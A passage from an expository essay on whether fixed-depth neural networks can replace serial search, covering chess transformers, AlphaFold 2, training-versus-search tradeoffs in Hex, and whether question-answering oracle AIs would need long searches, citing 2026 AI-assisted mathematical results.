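Two of the failures that Ruoss and colleagues describe also have little to do with depth. A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the transformer's input doesn't include earlier positions, so it can't tell when a draw by repetition is near. It also played indecisively in won positions, because the training labels gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning. A win in three moves was rated no better than a win in five, so the transformer could switch between plans without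 finishing the game. As a workaround, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the program did use some search once it was clearly winning.

Most losses to other programs, however, came from a single tactical blunder, which is the kind of mistake that a search can catch.

Better design has since raised the strength of a single pass. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2,374 for a network that runs once per move and uses less than a fiftieth of the computation of the 270-million-parameter transformer. The Chessformer network treats each square as a token and adapts its attention to the geometry of chess. Scoring every legal move raised its rating to 2,466. Its training data also came from search, through games Leela played against itself.

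This network has 15 layers, one fewer than the transformer it outperformed. Ruoss and colleagues varied depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Going from 8 layers to 16 raised puzzle accuracy only from 79.5% to 81.3%, and with 32 layers it was 79.5% again. The deeper networks were narrower, so depth may still be useful, but adding layers without adding parameters helped little.

### Long forced lines

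Forced checkmates give a clearer picture of what a single pass misses. In a mate in five, a player can force checkmate by the fifth move whatever the opponent does. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network on thousands of such puzzles:

| Forced mate in | Solved completely | Estimated share of correct first moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
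| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The network runs again for each of its moves, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every move preserves the mate, so longer puzzles give it more chances to go wrong. The last column corrects for this by roughly estimating how often the first move was right. For example, a correct first move turns a mate in five into a mate in four, so the estimate for mate in five is its solve rate divided by the rate for mate in four, or 58.0% divided by 77.2%. This assumes that the remaining positions are about as hard as the shorter puzzles in the test. The corrected accuracy still falls as the forced line gets longer.

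Network size may be part of the reason, along with serial depth. To check a mate in five by brute force, a circuit needs nine alternating levels, because there must be a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on. Nine levels are not many, but with 30 legal moves in each position, the circuit would have to cover 30<sup>9</sup>, or about 20 trillion, lines of play. A search avoids most of this work by using earlier results to decide what to examine next. A network that runs once is too small to cover the whole tree and has few layers to make such decisions, so it has to rely on patterns learned in training.

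Different training can improve these results without adding layers. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network on games against itself without search, its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. Training on puzzles alone raised its accuracy on the hardest general puzzles from 60% to 68%, but lowered its playing strength by about 260 points.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move a Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but another move ranked first by the end. Many of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the later layers favoured safer play. Shifting the network's internal vectors away from safety recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. A lack of layers can't explain these failures, because the network had already found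 the answer before the final layer.

A network can miss even a very short mate. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which a Leela network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and an immediate checkmate only 28.8%. They traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to a defensive concern.

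The chess results suggest that a single pass through the network can capture much of the value of search in familiar positions, but becomes less reliable as forced lines get longer. The network's fixed depth probably explains only part of that weakness.

### Language models at chess

General language models play worse than these specialised networks, even when they can reason in writing. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2,071, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2,730. The paper's own system, Queen, reached 2,697 without search. Queen connects a Leela network to a small language model, which names a move and explains it.

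Nearly all of Queen's chess ability comes from the Leela network. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports a rating of 2,987 for that network alone and 514 for the language model without it. Queen's own rating is based on only 32 games, all against engines, but the differences between the ratings are too large for that to matter much.

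Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at high reasoning effort, so they had far more serial steps available than one pass of a 15-layer network, but they lacked training in chess. A transformer built for language can learn the game well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama model reached an estimated rating of 2,630 after training on chess.

### Exchanging search for training

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training it takes to replace search. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then varied the size of the search from 1 to 512 positions.

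On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much computation in search. At equal strength, therefore,

search computation ∝ (training computation)<sup>−1.18</sup>,

because 10<sup>1.18</sup> is about 15.

Suppose a program trained for 3 hours needs 15 seconds to choose a move. With 30 hours of training on the same hardware, it could play equally well in 1 second per move. The extra 27 hours of training save 14 seconds per move, so the time saved exceeds the extra training time after about 7,000 moves. If the original program needed 225 seconds per move, reducing that to 1 second would take 300 hours of training in total.

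Training can replace search until the search contains only one position and the network's own choice decides the move. If evaluating a position still took the same amount of compute, replacing a search of 512 positions would take about 200 times as much training. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and explains that training needs so much because it has to improve answers across all the positions that might come up, while a search has to improve the answer for only one.

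The exchange rate between training and search may not be the same in chess or Go. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth of strength with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but that growth does not measure the exchange rate. Elo ratings also average over whole games, so two programs can be equally strong overall even if the one that searches is much better at long forced lines.

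Larger boards also need far more training. In Jones's experiments, adding one row and one column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. If this continued beyond 9 × 9, an 11 × 11 board would need about 49 times as much computation as a 9 × 9 board.

### Chess on boards of any size

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that determining who wins from a given position in chess on an n × n board takes exponential time, if no rule ends long games in a draw. A fixed-depth transformer within uniform TC0 therefore cannot solve the problem for boards of every size, and adding a chain of thought of polynomial length would not be enough. Unlike most limits on transformers, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

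The theorem has little bearing on the 8 × 8 board, which has a finite number of legal positions, roughly 5 × 10<sup>44</sup>. A table could in principle list the best move for each, so the obstacle is the table's size rather than the number of serial steps. The theorem doesn't limit how well a network's weights can approximate this table. The hard positions in its proof encode computations on huge boards, so they are a poor guide to positions in ordinary games.

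## Protein structure prediction without a search over shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. For decades, predicting that shape from the amino acid sequence seemed to require a search at least as large as the one in chess. Since 2020, neural networks with a fixed number of layers have predicted most protein structures accurately, often within minutes, without searching through the possible shapes.

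### Levinthal's paradox

In the late 1960s the biologist Cyrus Levinthal asked how long a protein would need to find its shape by trying every possibility. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives a standard version of the calculation. A chain of 101 amino acids has 100 links. If each link can take three positions, the chain has 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes. At 10<sup>13</sup> shapes per second, trying them all would take about 10<sup>27</sup> years. Karplus (1997) assumes 10<sup>70</sup> shapes for a chain of similar length and gets 10<sup>52</sup> years. Yet proteins generally fold within milliseconds to seconds.

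Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random. The calculation treats a protein like a ball rolling over a flat golf course, with nothing to guide it towards the hole. Zwanzig and colleagues worked out what happens if each wrong link costs a little energy. The links still flip at random between right and wrong, but they spend more time in the right position. The average time until all of them are right at once is roughly

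(1 + K)<sup>N</sup> / (N k<sub>0</sub>), with K = 2e<sup>−U/kT</sup>.

Here N is the number of links, k<sub>0</sub> is the rate at which a right link goes wrong, U is the energy a wrong link adds, and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. If U is zero, 1 + K is 3, as in Levinthal's count. If U is 2kT, 1 + K is only 1.27, and 1.27<sup>100</sup> is about 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup>. With the flipping rates that Zwanzig and colleagues assume, the chain then reaches its folded shape in about a second.

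The model is too simple to describe a real protein because it treats the links as independent. Real amino acids attract and repel one another, and these forces could favour conflicting shapes. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* explains that evolution has selected sequences with few such conflicts, so most of the forces favour the same shape.

### Hardness on a lattice

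In 1998, computer scientists Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton gave another reason to expect a long search. They proved that finding a protein's best shape is NP-hard in a simplified model, where the protein is a string of beads on a cubic grid. Some beads repel water, and the best shape puts as many of these as possible next to each other.

Their theorem covers every possible sequence, including those designed to encode other hard problems, but cells need only sequences that fold. A protein that took years to reach its best shape would be useless to the organism, and natural selection would tend to remove it. Proteins are also fairly short. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal’s Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, accept that the general problem is NP-hard but argue that chains of up to about 500 amino acids can still reach their best shape in a reasonable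 time. Part of such a chain can fold while the rest stays loose, which greatly lowers the energy barrier to folding.

*The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* raises the possibility that recent successes in structure prediction hint at P = NP, but says it is more likely that real folding is not NP-complete. The successes are not evidence for P = NP, because they concern natural proteins, which are a tiny and heavily selected share of all sequences.

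### AlphaFold 2 as a computation

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of related proteins, mostly from other species, which is information that a folding protein doesn't have. Software first searches databases for these sequences, then lines them up so that corresponding amino acids share a column (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

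This alignment contains clues about which parts of the protein touch. Suppose a large amino acid at position 12 fits against a small one at position 80. If a mutation puts a larger amino acid at position 80, the protein may no longer pack properly unless a smaller one replaces the amino acid at position 12. The two positions therefore tend to change together among the surviving relatives. This correlation suggests that they are close together in the folded protein, even though they are far apart along the chain.

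AlphaFold 2 searches stored sequences rather than shapes, and many computers can scan those sequences in parallel. One of its databases covers 2.2 billion sequences, each already subjected to natural selection in a living organism.

The network then computes a structure in three stages:

1. **Evoformer.** These blocks update two tables, one for the alignment and one with a vector for every pair of amino acids. Evidence from each table feeds into the other. The pair table also has to describe a shape that can exist in three dimensions. If A is 5 units from B and B is 5 units from C, for example, A can't be more than 10 units from C. Each block therefore updates the entry for a pair using the entries that link both its members to a third amino acid.
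2. **Structure module.** This part starts with all the amino acids at the same point and moves them into place. It treats them as separate pieces, even if that temporarily breaks the chain. In an intact chain, turning one link would swing everything after it, but separate pieces can all move at the same time.
3. **Recycling.** The network feeds its output back in as input and runs again.

The Evoformer has 48 blocks, each with its own weights, and the structure module runs one set of weights eight times, according to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the number of recycling rounds as three, which makes four passes in all:

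| Part | Blocks in one pass | Blocks in four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Evoformer | 48 | 192 |
| Structure module | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 56 | 224 |

A few smaller blocks prepare the input. Longer proteins take more work but no more blocks, so AlphaFold 2 is a fixed-depth network. With the later, faster code, one network takes about a minute to predict the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids and about two hours for one with 2,500. The reasoning behind the TC0 bound should apply to AlphaFold 2 too, since its blocks do arithmetic on short vectors and add up values over many positions. Unless P = NP, no such network could find the best shape for every sequence in the lattice model.

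A physical simulation needs far more serial steps than the network. It typically moves the atoms forward by about two femtoseconds at a time, so following a protein for one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. That is about two billion simulation steps for every network block, though the comparison is rough because a step and a block each contain many operations.

### Accuracy, depth and alignments

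AlphaFold 2 became famous in 2020 at CASP14, a blind test on unpublished protein structures. Its backbone predictions had a median error of 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) relative to the measured structures, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms. On 3,144 more recent protein chains with no closely similar structure in the training data, AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 ångströms.

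To find out how the network uses its depth, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 Evoformer blocks, which showed what shape the network would produce if it stopped at that block. For LmrP, a protein of 408 amino acids, the network had the right shape for both halves within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein of only 106, it rearranged the structure repeatedly and needed nearly its full depth. The network revises a single predicted structure at most 192 times, so it covers almost none of the shapes in Levinthal's count, although Jumper and colleagues describe this process as a search.

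Most proteins may need less depth than ORF8. *Match and Correct* (Khire, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026) studied 552 proteins in OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, with recycling turned off. The researchers trained simple models to read the distances between amino acids from the pair table after each block, then rebuilt a shape from those distances. They rated each shape by its TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and generally exceeds 0.5 when two structures share the same fold. The average score passed 0.5 by the ninth block and 0.7 by the 18th, levelled off, and rose again in the last third of the network. However, the study included only proteins that OpenFold predicts well, which probably leaves out some that need more depth.

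Jumper and colleagues report that recycling contributes "markedly" to accuracy. The effect of the alignment depends on how many relatives a protein has. Leaving out either of two large sequence databases lowered the average CASP14 score by only 0.4 or 0.7 points out of 100, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores changed very little, while a few changed by more than 20 points. Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and sequences beyond about 100 add little. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape in its early blocks, but not to refine it.

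### A learned energy function

An energy function gives every possible shape of a protein a number, which is lowest for the shape the protein actually takes. Older prediction programs searched for the lowest point of an energy function that people had designed. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) propose in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that AlphaFold 2 learned an approximate energy function in training. On this hypothesis, the alignment puts the network close to the lowest point, and the later blocks only have to move downhill from there.

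If so, AlphaFold 2 should be able to judge a shape even without an alignment. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, which are candidate shapes of varying quality. They gave the network a protein's sequence and supplied one decoy at a time through the input meant for known structures of related proteins. They deleted the decoy's sequence and nearly all of its side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids, so the network couldn't match the two sequences. The score for each decoy combined the network's confidence in its output with the similarity between that output and the decoy.

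| Method | Average rank correlation with true quality | Average TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 without an alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network trained to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

AlphaFold 2 could identify good structures that it couldn't generate itself. When it predicted the same proteins without a decoy or an alignment, its average TM-score was only 0.408.

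Some of these 133 structures may have been in AlphaFold 2's training data. But Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on decoys for CASP14 proteins, whose structures weren't available when AlphaFold 2 was trained, and it outperformed every method that had entered the contest for judging predictions.

They also added the missing search. One copy of AlphaFold 2 produced a shape and a second copy scored it. The program then repeatedly adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. The search raised the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins compared with ordinary AlphaFold 2 with three rounds of recycling, again without alignments. It sometimes got stuck on a poor shape. The search is serial because each new shape depends on the previous shape's score.

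These results are good evidence that AlphaFold 2 can score candidate shapes without an alignment, but not that it has learned the physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, to mean any function whose best value is near the natural shape. Khire and colleagues describe a rival view, in which the network uses evolutionary data to recognise a familiar fold and then makes fairly small corrections. They note that both views could be right. In either case, training does in advance much of the work that a search over shapes would have to repeat for each protein.

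### Questions that the structure doesn't answer

AlphaFold 2 is much weaker on some proteins that get their shape from contact with other proteins. Jumper and colleagues give the example of parts that bridge a larger complex. If the network is given only one chain, it lacks the information that determines the shape, and extra layers wouldn't supply that information.

Some proteins switch between two folds, such as KaiB, which is part of the daily clock of certain bacteria. AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. A single prediction therefore gives one fold and can miss the other, even if both are common in the cell.

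Single mutations are difficult for a similar reason. Ivankov and Finkelstein note that a protein's folded state is usually only a few kilocalories per mole more stable than its unfolded state, so changing one amino acid can unfold the protein. But one change hardly affects the alignment, and nearly all the training examples are proteins that fold. The network may therefore predict almost the same structure whether or not the mutant protein folds.

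A protein's final structure doesn't reveal the path the protein took to reach it. Khire and colleagues cite work by Outeiral and colleagues, which found that the intermediate shapes in structure predictors don't appear to follow physical folding. AlphaFold 2 was trained to predict the final structure, and nothing in that training rewarded it for learning the order in which the parts of a protein fold.

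### Drawing many samples and ranking them

Many newer models, including AlphaFold 3, generate structures by diffusion, starting from random noise. Different starting points can give different structures, so users can draw many samples and keep the one with the highest predicted confidence. Like sampling many tours, this is a runtime search that adds parallel computation but no serial depth. DeepMind used a small version of this search at CASP14, where it ran five trained networks on each protein and selected one result by predicted confidence.

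Sampling helps predict how an antibody, an immune protein, binds to its target, called an antigen. The two usually haven't evolved together over many generations, so alignments offer few correlated mutations to show where they touch. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that its model, OpenDDE, predicts these pairs better with more samples, and improves more than the open models Boltz-1, OpenFold3 and Protenix-v1 do. However, OpenDDE often produces a very accurate sample but ranks another first. AlphaFold 2 without an alignment, by contrast, could recognise a good structure but not produce one.

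Better information can improve predictions more than a larger search. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) introduces SoupFold, which combines the internal vectors of four models before it generates a structure. With 25 samples, SoupFold matched or beat choosing the most confident of 100 samples from separate models. It also beat OpenDDE, which the paper calls the strongest single model for antibodies and antigens, when OpenDDE had four times as many random starting points.

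A winning entry at CASP17, the 2026 contest, also used sampling and selection. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single-protein structures. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel, scores their candidate structures and selects the best. It also gathers more evolutionary data than usual, so the result doesn't show how much selection contributed.

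Other developers have focused on covering more proteins. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports on an open atlas of structures predicted by the model ESMFold2.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well general-purpose AI agents, which can write and run their own programs, predict protein structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them, and they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. They could carry out far more serial steps than AlphaFold 2's 224 blocks, but they lacked its training on measured structures.

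## Whether the most valuable questions for an oracle need serial search

An oracle is an AI system meant only to answer questions. AlphaFold 2 is a narrow oracle that takes a protein sequence and returns a structure. A general oracle would answer questions on any subject. Some researchers prefer oracles to agents, which act to reach a goal, because an answer has no effect until somebody uses it.

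A single forward pass might be enough for each answer if training could store everything an oracle needs. But if the most valuable questions need a long search, the oracle has to choose what to work out next, as an agent does.

### Six kinds of question

What theorists know about serial depth varies with the kind of question:

| Kind | Example | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Where was Marie Curie born? | One lookup, plus one for each fact that depends on an earlier one |
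| Diagnosis | Which illness explains these symptoms? | Constant if each symptom counts separately; NP-hard if causes can interact in any pattern |
| Forecasting | Where will these particles be in an hour? | P-complete for some physical models; often much less for a coarse answer |
| Design | Which delivery route is shortest? | Often NP-hard, so the main obstacle is total work |
| Proof | Does this statement have a proof of at most n lines? | NP-complete in standard formal systems |
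| Planning | What should I do first to reach my goal? | P-complete if chance plays a part; a power of log n if it doesn't |

In the simplest model of diagnosis, each symptom adds points for or against each illness, and the diagnosis is the illness with the highest total. A TC0 circuit can add and compare the points. A doctor who also has to choose the next test faces a planning problem.

How much serial computation a forecast needs depends on whether the system has kept track of the present. Liu and colleagues give the example of a video in which objects move out of view. A model that has tracked their positions needs only one more step to predict the next frame, while one that has lost track must replay everything that has happened since they left view.

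Theorists usually model planning under uncertainty as a Markov decision process, which specifies a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities and costs of each action's outcomes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best plan is P-complete. A planning problem can encode a circuit of AND and OR gates as a path that starts at the output and moves back towards the inputs. The planner chooses which input to follow at each OR gate, and chance chooses at each AND gate. The planner can be certain of reaching a 1 only if the circuit outputs 1.

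When outcomes don't depend on chance, planning means finding the best route through the states, and helpers can join pairs of short routes into longer ones, as they did with the pointer table. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this version parallelises well.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer from the theorem that a network of limited depth would have difficulty doing much planning in one pass. Their inference is reasonable for the hardest cases, but the theorem assumes that the input lists every state. A situation described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, so for many real planning problems the total amount of computation becomes an obstacle long before the number of serial steps does.

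### Answers that are easy to check

An oracle has to compute a new answer because it isn't stored anywhere. AlphaFold 2 can predict a new protein's structure in a few passes because new proteins resemble known ones. An oracle is more likely to need serial search when an answer is easy to check but nothing similar is known.

The Jacobian conjecture is a good example. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Fortune (2026) traces it to work by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939.

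In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. With u = 1 + xy, the map turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

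1. u<sup>3</sup>z + uy<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3xu<sup>2</sup>z + 3xy<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x<sup>2</sup>y − x<sup>3</sup>z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the third coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two coordinates are as easy to check. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point to three.

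The mathematician Terence Tao discusses the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He calls the verification extremely quick but thinks brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map. The determinant of a map of degree seven can have degree 18, so 1,329 of the determinant's coefficients have to cancel out. The map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Even if each of these could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10<sup>172</sup> maps to test.

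No feasible number of processors could test all the candidates in parallel. To find the map, a person or a model needs either a search that uses earlier results to decide what to try next, or an idea that explains why so much should cancel.

### How AI systems found new mathematics in 2026

It is hard to tell which of these Fable did. Shortly after the announcement, SonOfLilit noted in a forum post, *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, that no chain of thought had been published.

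More is known about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős found that a rescaled grid does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, some arrangements have at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

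OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no added software for searching through proof strategies. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians write that it produced the proof "in one shot". This means that nobody intervened, not that it took one forward pass. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimates that the full chain of thought had about 2,400 pages, or at most 1 to 2 million tokens, and cost no more than $100, assuming that the 120-page version OpenAI published is a twentieth as long as the original.

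The mathematician Arul Shankar, one of the nine, writes that the model went quickly through a great many ideas, most of them aimed at a counterexample, then worked methodically towards the proof once it reached the crucial idea. The model could have tried many of the early ideas in parallel, but the later work looks more serial. However, Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, which may make it look tidier than it was.

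Another of the nine, Will Sawin, explains why a search guided by steady improvement would probably have missed the answer. Erdős's grid comes from numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The natural next step, switching to a single richer number system, only reproduces Erdős's result. The proof uses an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems, and nothing in the earlier attempts suggests that this would help.

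Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an even longer search. An employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, which says that certain zeros of a function related to prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second session, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%.

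Most of the 60 copies did work that could run in parallel:

| Task | Copies |
|---|---|
| Developing the key ideas | 2 |
| Contributing ideas to those two | 13 |
| Trying to develop new ideas, without success | 30 |
| Checking the arguments | 13 |
| Helping to write the paper | 2 |

The two sessions produced 31 million tokens. Divided equally among 60 copies, that would be about 500,000 each, so even in this very wide search, each copy had enough tokens for a long series of dependent steps. It is unknown how many of those steps the result required.

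Google (2026) reports that teams of Gemini 3.7 Flash agents, which criticise and revise their work for hours or days, solved seven open problems.

### Systems that choose their own computations

Gwern Branwen made a more general case for search in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only supplies information or advice, so an oracle is one kind of tool AI. Branwen expects agents to outcompete tool AIs because people slow a system down when they have to approve its actions, and because a system gets better results when it can choose its own computations, such as which part of the input to examine, how long to continue, or which data to collect next.

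The unit distance proof illustrates the first reason, because a person who spent one minute approving each of the 2,400 pages in Rybin's estimate would need 40 hours. Results in Go fit the second reason, since search added more than 2,000 rating points to AlphaGo Zero's network.

Branwen's argument is about which systems will win in competition, so it doesn't show that any particular question needs search. It also combines two kinds of choice: what to think about next and how to act in the world. The unit distance model chose what to think about next, but according to OpenAI's account it only wrote text, so it was still an oracle to the person who asked the question. The copies of Claude ran 2,400 commands on a computer and downloaded 54 papers, which is closer to acting in the world. A need for search therefore doesn't by itself rule out an oracle, though it does rule out one that must always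 answer in a single pass.

### The case for quick answers

Many useful questions can be answered without discovering anything new. A doctor who recognises a rash or an engineer who spots a bad design draws on experience, which a network can get from training. The money at stake in such judgements may well exceed the value of a new theorem, especially if people ask for them millions of times a day.

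Some companies already sell models for this purpose. An appendix to *Ceiling of a Task* discusses Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. Jev makes one pass over its input and gives a probability for each possible answer. It is intended for classifying text, routing requests, extracting information and blocking unwanted content. The appendix treats these as tasks with a ceiling of 1, on which a chain of thought would use more computation without improving the answers.

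That is plausible for most of them, but the paper doesn't measure it, and tasks with the same name can need different amounts of serial work. Classifying an email as a complaint takes little, but classifying a program as one that will delete a user's files may require running it.

Longer reasoning also helps with some expert questions that have short answers. Liu and colleagues cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Accuracy kept rising with longer chains of thought, but levelled off with majority voting among separate answers.

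Sometimes the person asking can settle for an easier question. Liu and colleagues note that a program can check in polynomial time whether a number is prime, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding its factors on an ordinary computer. Someone who only needs to know that 253 isn't prime doesn't have to find its factors, 11 and 23.

Another option is to leave the search to people or ordinary software, as in chess programs that call a network during a search. The oracle can then remain a one-pass network, but the whole system still searches. A person who asks a series of questions, each based on the last answer, is also searching, but more slowly.

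*Ceiling of a Task* explains that a one-pass model can also check a chain of reasoning if each step follows from the question and a limited number of earlier steps, because the model can examine all the steps at the same time. The same is true of a fully written-out formal proof. If the chain contains only a conclusion, the paper argues, a shallow checker would also be a shallow solver. This is right when there are only 60 possible answers, since a circuit can test them all at once, but not for the Jacobian conjecture, which has far too many possible answers to test.

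### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious oracle in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" has no goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Ideally, it would weigh every theory:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory).

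Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of working if one theory is true and a 20% chance if its only rival is true, and the theories have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The drug's overall chance of working is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%.

A circuit can do this sum in parallel, but there are too many possible theories to list, and only a few fit the data well. Bengio and colleagues would use amortised inference, in which a network learns to approximate the probabilities directly. Much of the search for good theories would then happen during training.

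Amortisation could work well for questions that resemble one another, such as which of many similar drugs to test. But honest probabilities wouldn't be enough for questions that are serial in the average case. If the usual conjecture holds, a shallow network given a long list of random A5 shuffles could only assign equal probability to all 60 outcomes. This would accurately reflect what the network can work out, but it wouldn't help the person asking. However, amortisation doesn't require a single pass, so a Scientist AI could also reason step by step when a question needs it.

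### Long searches and short routes

The discoveries of 2026 are good evidence that search works, but weaker evidence that it was necessary. Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample gives a much shorter route to it. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, just as the counterexample sends three points to one. With the right restrictions, the set of such pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for that last step, but a page of algebra confirms it.

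SonOfLilit's experiment also suggests that the right hints can replace much of a search. One copy of Fable saw the counterexample and wrote a guide to finding it without revealing it. A second copy followed the guide, and SonOfLilit adjusted the hints until that copy found the counterexample.

In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure this. The difficulty of a proof is roughly

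2<sup>k</sup> + t,

where k is the number of bits of hints that an expert would need and t is the time the expert then takes to complete the proof. The first term counts all the possible hints of that length. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, although it was worth more here because almost everyone believed the conjecture.

Gowers's formula separates parallel work from serial work, though he wasn't concerned with parallel computing. With 20 bits of hints, a million helpers could each follow a different set of hints at the same time, so the first term mostly adds parallel work. Serial work has to come from t. Gowers guesses that the hints needed for the unit distance problem are fairly short. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that if someone had asked experts like them to look for a counterexample, they would have found it in about the time they spent studying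 the model's proof.

Rybin compares a curve published by OpenAI with the results expected from repeated independent attempts, and finds that longer reasoning improves success faster. If only the breadth of the search mattered, many short attempts should do as well as one long one. Rybin also estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. If every problem had a 0.4% chance of being solved, 1,000 attempts would solve about 98% of them. Rybin thinks it more likely that the model can solve a few of the problems and not the others, so repetition would add little. Both points favour long reasoning over repeated attempts, but they don't show how much of that reasoning is serial.

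Complexity theory can't settle whether a single question needs search, since a circuit that simply prints the Jacobian counterexample has almost no depth.

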